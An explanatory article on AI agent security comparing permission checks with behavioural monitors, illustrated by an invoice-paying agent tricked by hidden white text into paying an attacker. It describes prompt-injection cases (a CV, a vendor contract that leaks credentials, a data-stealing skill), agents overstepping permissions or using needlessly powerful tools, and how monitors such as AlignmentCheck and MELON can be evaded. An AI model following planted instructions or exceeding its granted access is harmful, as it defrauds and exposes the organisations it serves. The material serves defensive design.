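# Can behavioural monitoring replace identity-based access control for AI agents?

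## Agents, identities and the proposal to replace permissions with monitoring

Identity-based access control is a security method in which a computer system decides whether to carry out a request by checking who made it and what that requester is allowed to do. Most organisations control their employees' access to files and software this way, and have long done the same for automated programs. They now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses what to do next. An agent can do harm while using valid permissions, so some security writers propose judging agents by their behaviour or purpose instead of their identity. Whether that could work depends largely on what replacing identity would involve.

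### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is software that runs such a model in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals.

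Agents act through tools, which are outside functions or services such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. A tool call is one request to a tool, together with its arguments, such as an invoice number and an amount. According to *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), the agent obtains descriptions of the available tools, calls one with the required parameters, and receives a result, which may lead it to plan further calls. The agent's trace is the ordered record of these calls and results over a session.

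A conventional program makes calls in a sequence the programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out its sequence as it runs, from instructions in ordinary language and whatever else it reads. Whoever grants the agent its permissions therefore can't know exactly which calls it will make.

### Who is asking, and what it may do

A principal is a person, service or agent to which an organisation assigns permissions and attributes actions. A requester presents a credential (a token, key or certificate) to show which principal it is or what rights someone has delegated to it. Authentication is the check of that credential to establish who the requester is. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether the requester may perform the action.

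A static API key is in effect a long password that one program presents to another, and a bearer token works in much the same way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, points out that either one works for anybody who gets hold of it. Authenticating with a key or token therefore proves only that the caller has it. Many people also give agents their own passwords, and a service may then be unable to tell the agent's actions from its owner's. NIST wants organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates it.

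Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that the availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke, not what it is authorised to do. They add that a right to read a document need not include a right to send it to anyone. They also distinguish a permission, which allows one specific operation, from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive step.

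### Prompt injection, hijacked agents and misdirected agents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to redirect the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction, although the candidate never had access to the system. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and nothing inside the model firmly separates commands from data. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be reliably prevented because databases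 can keep commands and data apart. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be reliably preventable. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that they hold authority of their own and that a less privileged outsider can trick them into using it.

An attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the agent, such as an email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five partner agencies, describes phishing emails that carry prompts meant to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a vendor contract. The contract contains invisible instructions to collect every credential the agent can see and post them to an outside address, and the user still gets a good summary.

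A hijacked agent has valid credentials but pursues an attacker's goal. According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), an agent that reads a planted malicious instruction and ignores it has kept to its purpose, and only an agent's resulting behaviour can show that it has been hijacked.

A misdirected agent also acts wrongly with valid credentials, but without an outside attacker. Either its user asked for something improper or the agent made a mistake. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, describes an agent at a large retailer that could read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. It combined those two permissions in a way nobody had foreseen and disrupted a reconciliation process badly enough to draw regulatory scrutiny, though nobody had stolen a credential or installed malware. Banerjee does not name the company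 or specify the fault, so the example illustrates the category but is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturing company might use an AI agent for accounts payable. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up purchase orders in the company's records, and is allowed to pay invoices of up to $10,000 on its own. Larger invoices need a finance manager's approval.

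On Monday a packaging supplier emails an invoice for $6,200. The agent reads it, finds a purchase order for the same goods at the same price, and calls the payment tool with the amount and the supplier's bank account. The payment service confirms that the credential is valid and belongs to the accounts-payable agent, that this agent may pay invoices, and that the amount is within the limit, and then sends the money.

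On Tuesday an attacker sends an email that appears to come from the same supplier, with an invoice for $9,400. In white text on a white background, the attacker tells any automated assistant that the supplier has changed banks, that the finance department has approved the change, and that this invoice needs no purchase-order lookup. The model takes these lines as instructions, and the agent calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The payment service runs the same check as on Monday.

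| | Monday's payment | Tuesday's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | accounts-payable agent | accounts-payable agent |
| Credential | valid | valid |
| Operation | pay an invoice | pay an invoice |
| Amount (limit $10,000) | $6,200 | $9,400 |
| Result of the check | allow | allow |
| Destination, which the check ignores | the supplier's account | the attacker's account |

The payment service applies its own rules correctly both times, and the error is the agent's. Zhou and Zhang explain this kind of error by noting that information can inform a decision without granting authority. The agent can properly take the amount of an invoice from a supplier's email, but it also treated the email as approval for a change of bank account, which the email had no authority to give.

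A stricter permission that let the agent pay only accounts a human had put on file would have blocked Tuesday's fraudulent payment. It would not stop a dishonest supplier whose account is already on file from using hidden text to get paid for goods the company never ordered. So the example is evidence against one fairly loose permission, and only partly against permissions in general.

A misdirected agent can also make improper payments that each pass the check on the $10,000 limit. A clerk in a hurry might tell the agent to settle an $18,000 invoice as two payments of $9,000, which avoids needing the finance manager's approval. Or the agent might mistake a supplier's reminder for a new invoice and pay twice.

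One response is not to build such an agent. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strangers are not allowed to make payments from the company's account, so a model that reads their emails should not have the payment tool. This rule would exclude the accounts-payable agent, at least in this form, because its whole job is to read outsiders' invoices and pay them.

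### The proposal, and three senses of "replace"

The other response is that, if a permission check treats Monday's payment and Tuesday's alike, security staff should judge the agent by what it does, or why, rather than by who it is. *Intent is the new epicenter of agentic security*, from the market-research firm Forrester, puts the question as "What was the system trying to do?"

The tool for this is a behavioural monitor, a program that assesses an agent by its observed actions and raises an alert or blocks the action. On Tuesday, a monitor might detect that the agent skipped its usual purchase-order lookup before paying, or that it had never paid this account before. Some monitors use a statement of the agent's purpose, and could check whether the company owed the payment for goods it had ordered.

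Copty and colleagues at Microsoft state the idea most precisely. Ordinary authorisation checks whether an agent may invoke a tool. Their test also checks whether the call serves the purpose for which the organisation deployed the agent, so an authorised call can still be a violation. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use its permission to read email either to summarise meeting notes or to pick out password-reset links.

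It is still unclear what should happen to the permissions, because "replace" can mean at least three things with very different risks.

Under **removal**, the company gives the agent broad access and leaves every decision to the monitor. The accounts-payable agent could then pay any sum to anyone, and perhaps edit supplier records and run payroll, unless the monitor stopped it. Its reach, meaning the most damage it could do with its permissions, would include the loss of everything in the company's bank account, which a single missed fraud could cause. Serious damage does not require an attacker. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets or codebases. Removal would not have to abolish identity, because the company could still authenticate the agent, if only so that the monitor could compare its behaviour with the right agent's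 history.

Under **demotion**, permissions survive as a coarse outer limit, and the monitor makes the fine decisions inside it. The company might raise the agent's ceiling to $100,000, keep it out of payroll, and let the monitor judge each payment below the ceiling. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, combines two such levels. A program intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the permitted list. If a call would take the agent past a behavioural threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. If the threshold were four payments in a session, the fifth would trigger a pause and the threshold would rise to six. An agent that had made a mistake might reconsider, but a hijacked agent could repeat the request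 and get its fifth payment through. The hard limits in this design therefore matter much more against an attacker than the thresholds do.

Under **addition**, the company keeps its permissions exactly as they are and adds a monitor. The $10,000 limit stands, and the monitor can only refuse payments that the permission check would have allowed. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a layer compares each tool call with the user's current request and may narrow the agent's permissions. The paper guarantees unconditionally that the layer never widens those permissions, but it guarantees that the agent stays within the user's request only if the layer has correctly represented the request and the possible effects of the call. A monitor that misjudges a payment may delay payment to an honest supplier, but it cannot authorise anything the old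 permissions forbade.

Demoting permissions and adding monitoring to them can look identical from the outside, since in both cases the company runs a permission check and a monitor on the same call. They differ in whether the company loosened the permissions when it introduced the monitor.

Titles are a poor guide to whether an author proposes removal, demotion or addition. The remedies in TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, by the chief technology officer of the security firm Token Security, are closer to demotion than to the removal its title suggests. They include authorisation that adapts to context and behaviour, and a requirement that every action carry the originating user's identity and policy scope. Banerjee proposes addition, with tighter permissions than before, although his title suggests that identity is obsolete. His scheme issues agents short-lived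 certificates that cover a single task, and he writes that it is "only as trustworthy as the identity layer beneath it". Security Today (2026) says that the goal of continuous monitoring is "not to replace access reviews".

Published proposals to remove permissions entirely are hard to find. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) comes close by proposing a shift from "identity-based authorization" to "intent-based authorization", in which an agent has no fixed authority to act and a control layer derives that authority afresh from validated intent, context and policy. But the paper describes this shift as an extension of access control, and a policy must still allow the action.

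## What identity-based access control decides

The payment service in the invoice example either allows or denies each request. Every access-control system makes the same kind of decision, and the two most common designs differ in which facts about a request they can use.

### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control, administrators give each principal one or more roles and each role a set of permissions. A permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as reading purchase orders. Let *R(p)* be the set of roles that principal *p* holds, and *P(r)* the set of permissions belonging to role *r*. The system allows *p* to perform operation *o* on resource *x* if and only if *(o, x)* is in *P(r)* for at least one role *r* in *R(p)*.

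The manufacturing company could define an "accounts payable" role with permission to read supplier emails, look up purchase orders and pay invoices. An agent with this role can pay an invoice but can't run payroll. The role contains nothing about amounts, so it can't express the $10,000 limit.

Attribute-based access control can. Its function takes in attributes (recorded facts) of the principal, the operation, the resource and the circumstances, such as the time of day. A role can be one of these attributes. The company might allow a payment if the principal has the accounts-payable role, the destination account is on file, and either the amount is at most $10,000 or a finance manager has approved it. The two designs then give different answers to some of the agent's requests:

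| Request | Role-based rule | Attribute-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $6,200 to a supplier's account on file | allow | allow |
| Pay $14,000 to the same account without approval | allow | deny |
| Pay $9,400 to an account not on file | allow | deny |
| Pay $9,400 to an account on file, for goods nobody ordered | allow | allow |
| Run payroll | deny | deny |

The company could also deny the payment for goods nobody ordered by requiring the invoice to match a purchase order. The payment service would have to look up the order itself, in records that the agent can't change. If it relied on the agent to report a match, hidden text in an email could cause the agent to report a false one.

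Attribute rules can become numerous and hard to keep consistent. Next Generation Access Control, a standard that Booth and colleagues are considering for agents, represents the rules as a single graph that connects users, objects, attributes and policy classes.

### The path of one request

Zero Trust is a security design that decides each access request separately and grants no trust based on network location. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also known as NIST SP 800-207, sets out the US government's reference version, which divides the work among three components.

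Suppose the accounts-payable agent requests access to the payment service. A policy enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the service, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine applies the company's rules and logs its decision. If the engine allows the request, the administrator creates a credential for that session and has the gateway open a connection, then close it when the work ends, the session times out or a security alert arrives. The agent needs a separate decision to reach any other resource.

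A single session can contain many tool calls, so the gateway's position matters. Rose and colleagues compare the design to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone past it is trusted. The checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens beyond it, so they want it as close to the resource as possible. If the company's gateway decided only whether to open a session with the payment service, the agent could pay invoices of any size. To enforce the $10,000 limit, the gateway or the payment service has to check every payment.

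### Behaviour as an input to Zero Trust

Zero Trust already uses monitoring. Rose and colleagues list "measured deviations from observed usage patterns" among the attributes an access policy may include, and the policy engine can also use activity logs and reports of current attacks. Checks continue after access begins, and unusual activity can trigger a new authentication or authorisation. A later draft guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), also includes "user behavior consistency" among the criteria for access.

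Rose and colleagues distinguish engines that evaluate each request alone from "contextual" engines that also use the requester's recent history. In their example, a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100. A contextual engine may send an alert, but an engine that evaluates each request alone may flag nothing, because the employee's role permits each one. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual engines where the infrastructure can support them.

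In *Beyond Human Identity*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Mukhija and Gupta (2026) apply the same architecture to agents and point out that it does not require the requester to be human. They also note that new behaviour is suspicious in a conventional automated account but is a poor warning sign in an agent, because agents do new things all the time.

Zero Trust and behavioural monitoring are therefore only partly rivals. How far they compete depends on how the engine combines its inputs. Some engines require a request to meet every criterion. An agent can then lose access because of suspicious behaviour, but good behaviour can't gain it access that another criterion forbids. Other engines add up weighted inputs and allow the request if the total passes a threshold, so a long record of normal behaviour might outweigh a warning sign elsewhere. If the company treated its $10,000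 limit as one of these weighted inputs, the engine could approve a $14,000 payment from an agent with a good record. The limit would then no longer be binding, even though the design was still Zero Trust.

### How an agent gets an identity and delegated rights

The policy engine needs the identity of the program making a request. SPIFFE is a framework for giving workloads (running programs) cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, attests workloads, meaning it verifies facts about them before issuing their identities. Booth and colleagues consider this one way to identify and authenticate agents. Mukhija and Gupta recommend that an agent use its workload identity to obtain short-lived credentials for each task, and hold nothing worth stealing between tasks.

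An agent may instead act for a particular person, and OAuth is the usual standard for this. A finance clerk signs in and agrees to let the agent use certain functions of the payment service. An authorisation server issues the agent a token listing those functions. The agent presents the token with its requests, and the payment service checks what the token covers. The clerk never has to give the agent a password. OAuth is also the main authorisation method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

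According to Compass Security, an agent in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can act under its own identity, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. A "blueprint" holds the credentials used to authenticate, and each agent identity based on it holds the permissions. Someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may therefore affect every agent identity under it. Microsoft (2026) warns that teams often fail to establish whether an agent is using its own rights or a user's. After an incident, their logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

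Agents can also pass work to other agents. The accounts-payable agent might have a second agent extract the figures from an invoice. Under an OAuth extension called token exchange, the first agent can trade its token for a new one that identifies both the clerk and the agent now acting. Mukhija and Gupta want each new token to carry only part of the previous holder's authority. The second agent would receive permission to read one invoice but not to make payments, so hidden text in the invoice couldn't cause it to send money.

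Some tokens enforce this narrowing cryptographically. Zhou and Zhang describe a system built on macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. Each addition produces a new signature computed from the old one, and a recipient who has only the new signature can't recover the old one to remove the restriction. This doesn't ensure that the first token was suitably narrow. In that system, a model helps choose the initial permissions by matching them to the task.

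Organisations also need to be able to revoke rights. A standard called SCIM lets them create, update and revoke identities across several systems at once. Tokens issued earlier may still work after an identity is disabled, so Microsoft recommends a shutdown procedure that invalidates those too. Zhou and Zhang add that a second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, and that copied data remains after an agent loses access to the source. Mukhija and Gupta cite Cloud Security Alliance survey research in which 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership of their AI identities. Without an owner, it is unclear who should notice that an agent no longer needs its access.

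### What the system guarantees, and when

James Anderson's 1972 security study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Anderson required it to be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough that people can verify it works correctly.

If an access-control system meets these requirements, it limits what an agent can do regardless of what the model decides. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define an agent's effective authority, *E*, as the set of all operation–resource pairs that it can cause the deployment to perform, whether directly or through credentials and tool servers it can access. Every agent action that takes effect must belong to *E*, and the agent's reach is the greatest loss that any sequence of actions from *E* could cause. Neither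 *E* nor the reach depends on the model's instructions, its training or the emails it has read. Parkinson and colleagues accordingly treat the model and everything in its context as potentially hostile.

This guarantee covers only what the rule checks. A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't limit the total, since twenty such payments would each pass and add up to $200,000. To cap the total, the system must keep count across payments. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on file guarantees that no other account receives money, however many times the agent tries to pay it.

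A permission check doesn't need to predict what an agent will do, because it can refuse a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. Shi and colleagues argue that static permissions are structurally incapable of governing agents, but their proof is about prediction. They describe an agent instructed to simulate a computation and perform a forbidden deletion if the computation finishes. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary computation will finish, so none can determine in advance, for every such agent, whether it will attempt the deletion. Shi and colleagues have a stronger point when they observe that a deceived agent keeps all its rights, because a permission check doesn't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take.

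Real systems can fail each of Anderson's requirements. The first requires that nothing can bypass the check, and Rose and colleagues say that resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point. An API key left in a file the agent can read might let it bypass the check, and a default setting can do the same. According to Microsoft's documentation, an organisation that runs agents on Entra has no enforcement boundary unless it sets a policy that blocks unapproved agents, because Entra otherwise allows every token request from an agent identity. Many organisations may also check at the wrong time. In a survey by the security firm Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, only 34% of respondents said they evaluate an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action (Alger, 2026, *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*).

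Tampering is possible if an attacker, or the agent, can change the rules or the component that applies them. Rose and colleagues note that a compromised policy administrator could allow access that the policy forbids. They put the decision-making components on a logically separate network that ordinary resources can't reach directly, and want administrators to log every configuration change.

The check that enforces hard limits must be small enough to test thoroughly, which is a reason to keep behavioural analysis out of it. Programmers can test a rule about an amount and a list of accounts that thoroughly, but not a language model that judges whether a payment looks reasonable, or a score that combines dozens of signals. A company can still use such judgements, but letting them override the simple rule weakens the guarantee that the limits will hold.

 

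Even a well-designed check may protect less than it seems to if agents can act through one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent without access to some data may still have authority to approve another principal's access to it. The accounts-payable agent might be unable to add a bank account to the supplier records but able to ask a second agent to do it. The rule about accounts on file would then stop very little, and the company would have to work out what the two agents can do together.

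### Why the limit is often loose

A reference monitor can reliably enforce a limit that is far too broad. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the privileges its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at five levels. For the accounts-payable agent, these would cover which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the payment tool, which amounts and accounts it may enter, how much supplier data the tools return, and what rights it passes to other agents.

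To apply least privilege, someone must know in advance what access a job requires, which is hard when an agent decides which calls to make as it runs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for such agents but leave the question open.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to repair code, which requires write permission, and the one after might involve a different repository.

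The user could approve each extension separately, but people tire of such requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This may be because most requests were harmless, or because users had stopped reading them.

Excess rights also build up gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the fixes require. Rights that look modest separately can be powerful together, as when an agent can use email, files and a code repository. The software may also offer few narrower permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that fine-grained control is uncommon and cites IronClaw, an agent system with only four kinds of permission.

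### Measurements of excess permissions

Few studies directly measure how many of an agent's permissions go beyond its needs. In the Cequence survey, according to Alger, only 33% of agents had least-privilege access, while 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Both figures are self-reported, and Cequence sells security products. Still, the contradiction between the two figures suggests that confidence is a poor guide to what agents can do. AlgeriaTech reports a finding by another vendor, Opsin, that 60% of agents provisioned beyond their organisation's default settings had "allow-all" access. That figure excludes agents still on the default settings, so it isn't the share of all agents with such access.

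The largest dataset, from Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), covers 2.4 million human workers and 3.6 billion permissions. The study, conducted jointly with the authorisation company Oso, counted which permissions people used over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Some of the unused 96% may therefore be necessary for rarer tasks, such as closing the annual accounts. The figure matters for agents to the extent that they inherit their users' permissions, and the study doesn't establish how often they do.

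*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,562 applications that connect agents to tools. It found network functions in 1,438 of them and functions that use system resources in 1,237. Powerful functions are therefore common, but many of the applications may need them.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found that 6,590 of 68,312, or just under 10%, took actions beyond what a user's task allowed or required. One skill, meant to chart the user's working sessions, also told the agent to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them to an outside account. The study counted excessive actions rather than unused permissions, but denying the agent permission to send data outside would have blocked this transfer.

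Models may also use excess rights when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was sufficient, after reviewers had removed cases where it wasn't. It reports that six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much of the excess comes from granting rights by role. The test used 600 tasks in an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, and gave the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest. Limiting permissions by the agent's department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure created by granting every permission. When a trained classifier also chose permissions for each task, the reduction rose to 84.4%. The 84.4%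 includes permissions the classifier wrongly removed, and 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that this share should be below 10% for a system to be fit to block tasks in practice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. Noyan's figures suggest that a company using his classifier to do this would greatly reduce what its agents could access, but about one task in five would fail or need someone to grant more access.

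## What a behavioural monitor observes and can stop

When an agent's permissions are broad, a behavioural monitor has to pick out the harmful actions among those the permission check allows. Monitors differ in what they observe, what they compare it with, and when they act.

A monitor may read the whole trace or only part of it, such as the tool names. Many agents also write out their reasoning before a call, and a monitor can read that too. In Tuesday's invoice fraud, the tool names show that the agent paid without looking up a purchase order. The arguments contain the attacker's account number, and the result of the earlier call that fetched the email contains the hidden instructions. A monitor that reads only tool names could therefore detect the missing lookup but not the new account.

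| Family | What it reads | What it compares this with | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitor | systems used, calls made, data handled | the agent's past behaviour | during or after the session |
| Trained detector | tool names and counts, or the full text | patterns learned from example traces | mostly after the session |
| Language-model judge | the request, the actions, sometimes the results | the user's request | before a call runs |
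| Re-execution | tool results and the next call | what the model does without the user's request | before a call runs |
| Written rules | whatever facts the rule names | conditions a person has set | mostly before a call runs |

### Baselines of normal behaviour

User behaviour analytics software learns which systems each employee normally opens, when they log in and how much data they use, then flags departures from that pattern. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by a security officer at Exabeam, which sells such software, explains why these patterns transfer poorly to agents. Activity at 3 a.m. is a warning sign in an office worker but not in an agent that runs all day. An agent may also contact dozens of services within seconds, and it decides for itself how to complete a task.

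The article recommends a separate baseline for each agent, covering the applications, data and privileges it normally uses. For the accounts-payable agent, the baseline might show that it almost always looks up a purchase order before paying and that it has paid the same 40 accounts for months. Tuesday's payment departs from both patterns, but so does the first payment to an honest new supplier if the agent finds the order some other way, such as in an attachment. If the company widens the baseline to allow for such payments, the monitor will miss more fraud. The baseline may also go out of date when the company changes the agent's model or adds a tool.

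### Detectors trained on example traces

A trained detector learns from traces already labelled as hijacked or harmless. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of the simpler ones uses the number of times the agent called each tool, plus ten general features such as the length of the trace and the share of calls that change something. It flags the trace if the weighted sum of these values reaches a threshold. Other detectors use the order of the calls or the full text.

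New tools cause trouble because the detector has no weight for them. A trace made up entirely of new tools has a count of zero for every tool the detector knows, and here those zeros pushed the score towards "hijacked". When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the share of harmless traces the detector flagged rose from 19% to 66%. A second detector, which reads the order of the calls, had a similar fault, but hiding some tool names during its training kept its false alarms nearly flat.

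A monitor can also be trained to detect an agent's own errors. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in copies of correct traces, such as a wrong argument, a pointless loop, or further work after the task was finished. They used most of the resulting 63,484 traces to train a small language model that checks a running agent at fixed intervals. If the model finds a fault, it identifies the first bad step, and the software halts the agent and returns it to the state before that step. Such a check might catch the accounts-payable agent paying an invoice twice, but if the second payment goes out between checks, rolling back the agent won't reverse it.

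### Judges that compare actions with the request

A language-model judge needs no history of the agent from earlier tasks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental judge from Meta. Each time the agent chooses an action, a second model receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the new action. It records its observations, reasons about them, and returns true if the agent is pursuing an unintended goal and false otherwise.

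The judge's instructions are lenient. It should flag an action only if it has some effect and is clearly unrelated to the request. It should pass related actions that aren't direct steps towards the goal, and unrelated ones that do nothing, such as waiting. If in doubt, it should pass the action. In one logged example, a user asked an agent to look at two people's websites and send each of them feedback. The judge passed the agent's visit to the first site, then flagged its next visit, to a site the user hadn't mentioned.

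AlignmentCheck withholds tool results from the judge. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a web page could redirect the judge as well as the agent. The instructions could still reach the judge if the agent repeats them in its reasoning.

This precaution would probably make AlignmentCheck miss Tuesday's fraud. Suppose a clerk has asked the agent to pay the day's supplier invoices. The judge receives that request and a matching call that pays $9,400 to a supplier. It doesn't receive the email, so it can't detect that the account number came from hidden text. It might still flag the payment if the agent wrote that it was skipping the purchase-order lookup because of instructions in an email. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that agents often state their reasons this way, but nothing forces them to. If the hidden text had instead instructed the agent to send the supplier list to a stranger, the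 judge could have flagged the call because it plainly didn't match the clerk's request.

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier judge, does read tool results. It uses a language model to extract a list of tasks from the user's messages and every instruction from the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results. The model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each user task. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, the shield treats it as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, the shield passes it to the agent with a warning attached.

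Any total above zero passes, so an attacker needs only an instruction that seems slightly useful. A monitor also can't treat all outside text as suspect. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete everything on a to-do list. The list is a tool result, and it includes a legitimate instruction to pay the electricity bill.

### Running the agent again without the request

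Re-execution tests whether an action depends on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent follows the planted text and largely ignores its user. If *T* is the user's request, *A* the agent's past actions and *O* the tool results so far, then in a hijacked session

*P*(next action | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ *P*(next action | *O*).

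In a harmless session, removing the request should make the agent's next action much less likely.

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time on the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It stores every tool call the model makes in these masked runs. Before a real call executes, MELON converts it and the stored calls into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and stops the agent if the real call's similarity to any stored call is above 0.8, where the maximum is 1. MELON keeps calls from earlier steps because a hijacked agent may finish some of the user's work before turning to the attacker's.

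The test works badly when the user has told the agent to follow outside instructions. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked for something like the to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are real security risks. But an accounts-payable agent gets such requests all day, because an honest invoice is also an outsider's instruction to pay a certain account. The masked run might attempt both Monday's and Tuesday's payments, and MELON would then stop both.

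It also compares only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it, and about 73% of them worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The paper's claim to a provable defence applies to a version that averages similarity scores over *n* different neutral requests. If harmless actions have an expected similarity of *μ* and the alarm threshold is *θ*, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²). With *μ* = 0.3, *θ* = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, this bound is about 0.0003. It assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when one model reads the same email each time. This version would also need 100 extra runs for every step the agent takes.

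### Written rules over traces

A company can also write down what the agent must not do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a set action, or have the agent's model reconsider. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule allows transfers to family members and requires confirmation if the money would go to a different Bob.

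A rule for the accounts-payable agent could look like this:

```
rule @require_order_lookup
trigger pay_invoice
check !found_matching_order
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before every payment, ordinary code searches the trace for a purchase-order lookup that returned the same supplier and amount. It finds one on Monday, so the payment goes ahead, but finds none on Tuesday, so the software holds the $9,400 for a person to review. Hidden text can't make this check accept a lookup that never happened. An attacker who knew the rule could copy the details of a genuine open order into the fake invoice and let the agent look it up. The company would need a second rule about new bank accounts to stop that.

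Rules are predictable, but they cover only what their author foresaw. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples. One of its rules, about deleting critical configuration files, applied only to the files named in the examples. Another, for a robot arm, was meant to prevent harmful spills but banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

### What no monitor of a single run can enforce

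A monitor cannot enforce some rules, even if it never misjudges an action. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a program can enforce by watching one execution and halting it when necessary. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows at some definite step, after which nothing the agent does could make the execution acceptable. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

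"Never pay an invoice before looking up its purchase order" is a safety property. The monitor can detect a violation when the agent attempts the payment call and halt the agent just before that call runs.

According to Schneider, however, a monitor that judges each execution on its own can't enforce rules about information flow. Suppose a company keeps a confidential list of the highest prices it will pay, and forbids the agent to let this list influence its emails to suppliers. The agent reads the list and a purchase order, then writes to a supplier that $6,200 is too much. It may have written this because the list sets a maximum of $6,000, or because the order shows $5,900. One trace isn't enough to tell which, so someone would have to change the list, run the agent again and compare the emails.

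The company can instead enforce a stricter rule that bars an agent from sending outside email for the rest of the session once it has opened the price list. This prevents leaks by email but also blocks many harmless messages. Re-execution is another way around the limit, because it compares two runs. MELON changes the user's request and runs the model again to estimate whether an action depends on that request, which is a question about information flow.

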